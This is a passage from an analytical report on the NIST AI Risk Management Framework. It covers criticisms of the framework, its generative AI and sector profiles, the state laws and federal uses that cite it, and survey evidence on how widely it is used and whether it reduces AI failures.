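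NIST answers that it is not a regulator, and the 2020 Act called for a voluntary framework. This is a good defense of the agency, but it does not address EPIC's point about what voluntary guidance can achieve. NIST concedes in the framework that using it will not alone give organizations the right incentives. Even if a careful hospital does everything in the example above, a careless one can buy the same tool without reading the framework. EPIC's complaint is therefore better directed at Congress than at NIST.

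NIST had more choice about risk thresholds. Because each organization sets its own risk tolerance, a company that profits from a system can decide how much risk other people should bear. The advice to stop work on a system with "unacceptable" risks has the same weakness, since the organization usually decides which risks are unacceptable. NIST replies that acceptable risk depends on context and that the text had to fit every sector. No single error rate could suit both emergency triage and film recommendations.

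The reply explains why there is no universal number, but NIST could have given organizations a method for choosing their own. Avanade's reviewer asked for "simple guidance" on setting a tolerance, and the final text contains none. The reviewer had also warned in March that companies' existing risk programs cover risks to the company, so adding AI to them could hide harm to everyone else. NIST kept its advice to do so. Map 5.1 partly protects against this by calling for estimates of the harm to individuals and society, but only if the organization chooses to use it.

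The framework also depends on measuring risk and trustworthiness, but NIST acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for both. It adds that people can oversimplify or game measurements, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. A vendor's metrics may not match its customer's, and the vendor may not disclose them. Measure 1.1 calls for organizations to document the risks they cannot measure. Doing so is honest, but an organization can complete the paperwork for a risk without knowing how large the risk is.

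NIST has been working on the problem, which is closer to its traditional expertise than corporate policy is. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It also took comments until 6 October on the TEVV-Athlon, a draft method for evaluating AI systems, according to the NIST page for the laboratory's AI program. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. These efforts came more than three years after the framework, and the hospital could not learn from a model's general grade how many of its own patients the tool will miss.

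NIST also released the framework without evidence that using it makes AI systems safer. It left to later work the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness.

### Profiles and revisions since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after the last workshop and two months before version 1.0. The framework only briefly mentions generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told NIST to write a companion document on generative AI, and the agency released the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confident false statements, leaks of private data and easier access to information about weapons. It suggests more than 200 actions to address these risks, organized under the framework's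 existing subcategories. The order is no longer in effect, but the profile is still available.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for revising the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted in the notice on the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023).

Taken literally, the instruction would remove very little. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in version 1.0. Diversity, equity and inclusion do appear, most prominently in the title of the third Govern category, which calls for prioritizing them in the workforce. Read more broadly, the instruction could also affect Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training AI models, the advice to use demographically diverse teams, and parts of the section on fairness. The Generative AI Profile discusses misinformation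 and environmental costs directly, but the instruction mentions only the framework.

NIST had planned to revise the framework after people had used it for several years and researchers had advanced the field, according to the public engagement page of its *AI Risk Management Framework* site. In version 1.0, it also promised a formal review by 2028. NIST now says on the site's main page that a revision is under way. It has given no release date, and version 1.0 remains the current edition.

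NIST has continued to write profiles. It took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI concerns to its separate Cybersecurity Framework, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. While NIST was drafting the AI framework, the technology trade group ITI had asked it to link its AI guidance clearly to its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. On 7 April 2026 NIST published a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which is meant to help operators choose risk management practices.

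The framework's name may change because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST has renamed its laboratory's AI program the "SI Program", but the program's page still lists a contact address for the "AI RMF Team". Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, reports that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

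## What laws, companies and surveys show about the framework's influence

The framework is now a common reference in American AI policy, but it has little legal force. There is also no good evidence that organizations using it have fewer failures. Montana names it in a statute, Texas names the framework's Generative AI Profile, and the Treasury Department adapted the framework for financial firms in 2026. In a recent international survey, a third of respondents said it influences how they manage AI.

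Evidence of one kind of influence does not prove another. A citation of the framework by a legislator or a company shows only that someone knew of it and thought it worth naming. A legal provision can show more while it is in force, because its text sets out what a company gains by following the framework. Use inside a company produces other evidence, such as test results or a canceled product. To show that the framework changes how AI systems perform, researchers would have to compare failures at organizations that use it with failures at similar ones that do not.

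### State laws

Colorado gave the framework a larger legal role than Texas or Montana did, but in an act that never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) wanted to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that weigh heavily in decisions such as whom to hire. A company using one would have had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the framework, the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or a comparable framework. What was reasonable would also have depended on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

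The act also offered a defense to companies sued by the state attorney general. A company had to show that it had found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one the attorney general had approved.

It is unclear what complying with the NIST framework would have meant in court. The framework's outcomes are optional, so a company could have argued that it complied while ignoring most of them. ISO/IEC 42001 would have been easier for a judge to apply, because it sets requirements that an outside auditor can check.

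On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which does not mention NIST. It requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and lets people correct their data and ask for human review if the decision goes against them. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, lists the risk management program and the duty of reasonable care among the requirements legislators removed. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, whether or not they follow any framework.

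The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the January date and described the 2024 act as "never implemented", which means no company had the chance to use the framework defense.

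Texas's law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a company is not liable for a violation it finds through an internal review if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Version 1.0 of the main framework would presumably qualify, although legislators did not name it. A company that learns of a violation from user feedback or its own adversarial testing gets the same protection without following any framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* interprets the law the same way.

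The Texas defense probably covers few cases, because most of the law's prohibitions apply only to intentional conduct. For example, a company may not build AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove that intent. An employer whose hiring tool produced unequal results through carelessness would not need the defense. The defense could matter if internal reviewers found that one team had deliberately built the tool to reject older applicants. Without it, the company would face a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 if a court decided that the violation could not be cured.

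The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the NIST framework, an ISO standard or another recognized framework. The operator can write the policy after putting the system into service, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The law cites the ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a mistake for 42001.

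The Texas and Montana laws both refer to the latest version of NIST's text. NIST will change what Montana operators have to consider when it finishes revising the framework, without a vote in Montana. A new edition of the profile would change the Texas defense in the same way.

### Federal agencies and financial firms

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework, where appropriate, into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. He also told the White House budget office to draw on the framework when setting minimum practices for agencies that use AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety. The budget office issued those rules in March 2024.

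President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced its rules that April. Agencies still have to test high-impact systems, assess their effects and monitor them, so practices like the framework's outlasted the order. It is less clear that NIST deserves the credit, because Biden's order attributed the practices jointly to the framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and testing a system before using it was not a new idea.

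In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would have required federal agencies to use the framework. Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025.

The most detailed federal use of the framework came under the Trump administration. On 19 February 2026, the Treasury Department released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which a group of regulators and financial companies helped develop. In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector*, the department said it "adapts" NIST's framework to the industry's operations, regulations and consumer protection concerns. Treasury also promoted it as a way for financial institutions to adopt AI faster.

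The financial version includes some of the method that the original leaves out. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it has 230 control objectives and a guide of more than 400 pages with examples of the evidence an auditor might look for. A bank's auditor therefore has something specific to check, which the hospital in the earlier example lacked.

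The financial framework is not binding. The law firm ZwillGen calls it "soft law" in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), but expects it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contracts, even where no regulator formally adopts it. Ignoring it could then hurt a bank. Banks were better prepared than most organizations to use such a document because regulators had spent years examining how they validate their statistical models before the framework existed. Other industries may not get the same value from it.

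### Crosswalks and international standards

NIST has tried to spread the framework abroad partly through crosswalks, which are tables that match provisions in one document with related ones in another. One covers ISO/IEC 42001, as AgentScout's *AI Governance Week* (2026) noted. That standard came out in December 2023, eleven months after the framework, and sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to control its AI work.

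The estimates of harm under Map 5.1 overlap with ISO/IEC 42001's required assessment of how an AI system affects people and society, so a company that has done one can reuse much of the work for the other. But a match in a crosswalk means that two documents cover the same subject, and meeting one does not necessarily satisfy the other. NIST allows an organization to skip Map 5.1, while a company that wants an ISO certificate has to complete the assessment.

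NIST has also worked with government bodies in Singapore and Japan on crosswalks, which map the framework to their guidance. These help companies that operate in several countries, but they are weak evidence that anyone abroad has adopted the framework, because officials can map two documents to each other without changing either.

Shared wording is also weak evidence that NIST influenced international standards, because NIST borrowed much of that wording from them, including its definitions of reliability and safety. There is little sign that the framework's more distinctive terms, such as the names of its core functions, entered ISO/IEC 42001, which follows the structure of ISO's other management standards.

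The framework is now part of the international vocabulary of responsible AI, though others wrote much of that vocabulary first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, defines 14 aspects of responsible AI and lists the NIST framework as a reference for 10 of them. It lists the European Union's ethics guidelines and the OECD's AI principles, both from 2019, for 13 each. The NIST framework is the only reference it lists for factuality, the accuracy of what a system produces.

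### How many organizations use it

NIST says that Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services have praised the framework. Praise is easy to give, and a company that would rather avoid binding rules has a reason to praise voluntary ones. Company documents are somewhat better evidence of the framework's influence. Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* uses the names of the framework's core functions to describe how the company builds generative AI products, and Google organized its February 2025 *Responsible AI Progress Report* around them.

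These reports show that the framework has shaped how the companies describe their work, but not whether it changed which tests Microsoft or Google ran or which products they held back. Both companies had responsible AI programs before 2023 and could have sorted existing work under NIST's headings. Amazon Web Services went further with ISO/IEC 42001, announcing in November 2024 that an outside body had certified several of its AI services under that standard. NIST offers no certificate for its own framework, so customers have no equivalent way to confirm that a supplier follows it.

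The best recent figure on wider use comes from a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey. It covered nearly 500 respondents in several regions and began in December 2025, according to a presentation by the bank MUFG (2026). Respondents identified the regulations and standards that influenced their responsible AI practices, and Stanford HAI published these results:

| Influence | Share of respondents |
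|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 60% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% |
| NIST AI RMF | 33% |
| No regulatory influence | 12% |

One third is a large share for a voluntary American document in an international survey, and it gives some support to the advocates who cited wide adoption when they asked Congress for more money. The framework and the ISO standard were both new to the results, so there are no earlier figures to show whether either is becoming more widely used.

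The 33% measures reported influence, which can be slight. A manager who borrowed a few definitions from the framework could give the same answer as one who built a testing program around it. The published results also don't break the figure down by core function, so it is unclear from them whether organizations mostly wrote policies under Govern or also did the harder work under Measure.

Other surveys suggest that organizations find it easier to write AI policies than to make them work. In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap*, 87% of organizations had formal principles or policies for governing AI, but only 22% said their arrangements worked effectively in practice. Another 56% said they had good structures but carried them out inconsistently. The survey covered AI governance in general, so its results don't distinguish organizations that use the NIST framework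 from those that rely on something else.

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) describes a 2026 poll of more than 3,400 people working in audit, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields. ISACA reported separately that only 12% said their organization had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Fifty-six percent did not know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident. Manage 2.4 in the framework covers this kind of preparation.

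The 12% and the 33% come from different samples, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. A company can also have a shutdown process without testing it regularly. Even so, if a third of organizations were following the framework closely, more of them would probably know how to turn their systems off.

### Whether the framework changes results

No published study appears to compare AI failures at organizations that use the framework with failures at similar organizations that do not. The surveys come closest because they include questions about incidents, but their published results do not separate users of the framework from others.

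The general trend is discouraging. In the AI Index and McKinsey survey, the share of organizations reporting three to five AI incidents rose from 30% to 50% in a year, according to AI News, and the share rating their response to incidents as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. Stanford HAI found that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies dropped from 24% to 11% over roughly the same period. The rise in incidents alongside policies doesn't show that policies are useless, because companies were also using more AI, and staff who look for failures tend to find them.

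Suppose one company follows the framework, runs 40 AI systems and records four incidents in a year. Another ignores it, runs ten systems and records two. The first company has twice as many incidents, but half as many per system. If the second company does not track failures, its true rate could be even higher. A fair comparison would account for the number of systems, how heavily people use them, how serious each failure was and how hard each company looked for failures. It would also account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to adopt the framework.

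Few organizations could supply such data. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. When asked what made it difficult to report on AI governance, 61% of respondents chose a lack of tangible metrics, the most common answer.

Evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models is just as limited. No study seems to have checked their practices against the framework's 72 outcomes. Stanford HAI reported that nearly all of these developers publish results of capability tests, while few publish results of tests for safety, fairness and similar qualities. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on what they disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell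 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may reflect changes in the index. Still, NIST lists transparency as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and it has not improved steadily despite several years of praise for the framework.

Supporters can reasonably answer that the framework was never likely to reduce failures directly, but that it gave legislators, regulators and companies a common vocabulary, which made more specific rules easier to write. The Treasury's financial framework is good evidence for this. Its developers started from NIST's text and added the controls that NIST had left out, under a president who had revoked his predecessor's order on AI. Legislators in Colorado and Texas could also refer to NIST's framework instead of writing their own risk management standard.

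Skeptics can reply that a company free to choose its own outcomes and risk tolerance can cite the framework without changing much. The surveys fit this reading better, since formal policies are much more common than policies that people think work. The claim that later rules depended on NIST is also weaker after Colorado legislators rewrote their law in 2026, dropping the framework and replacing it with specific duties to consumers.

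Both readings can be right, depending on whether anyone outside the company checks its work. A bank has a reason to produce evidence under the financial framework if its examiners ask for it. Those examiners would also see both the bank's risk records and its failures, so they may be the first people able to find out whether the two are closely related.
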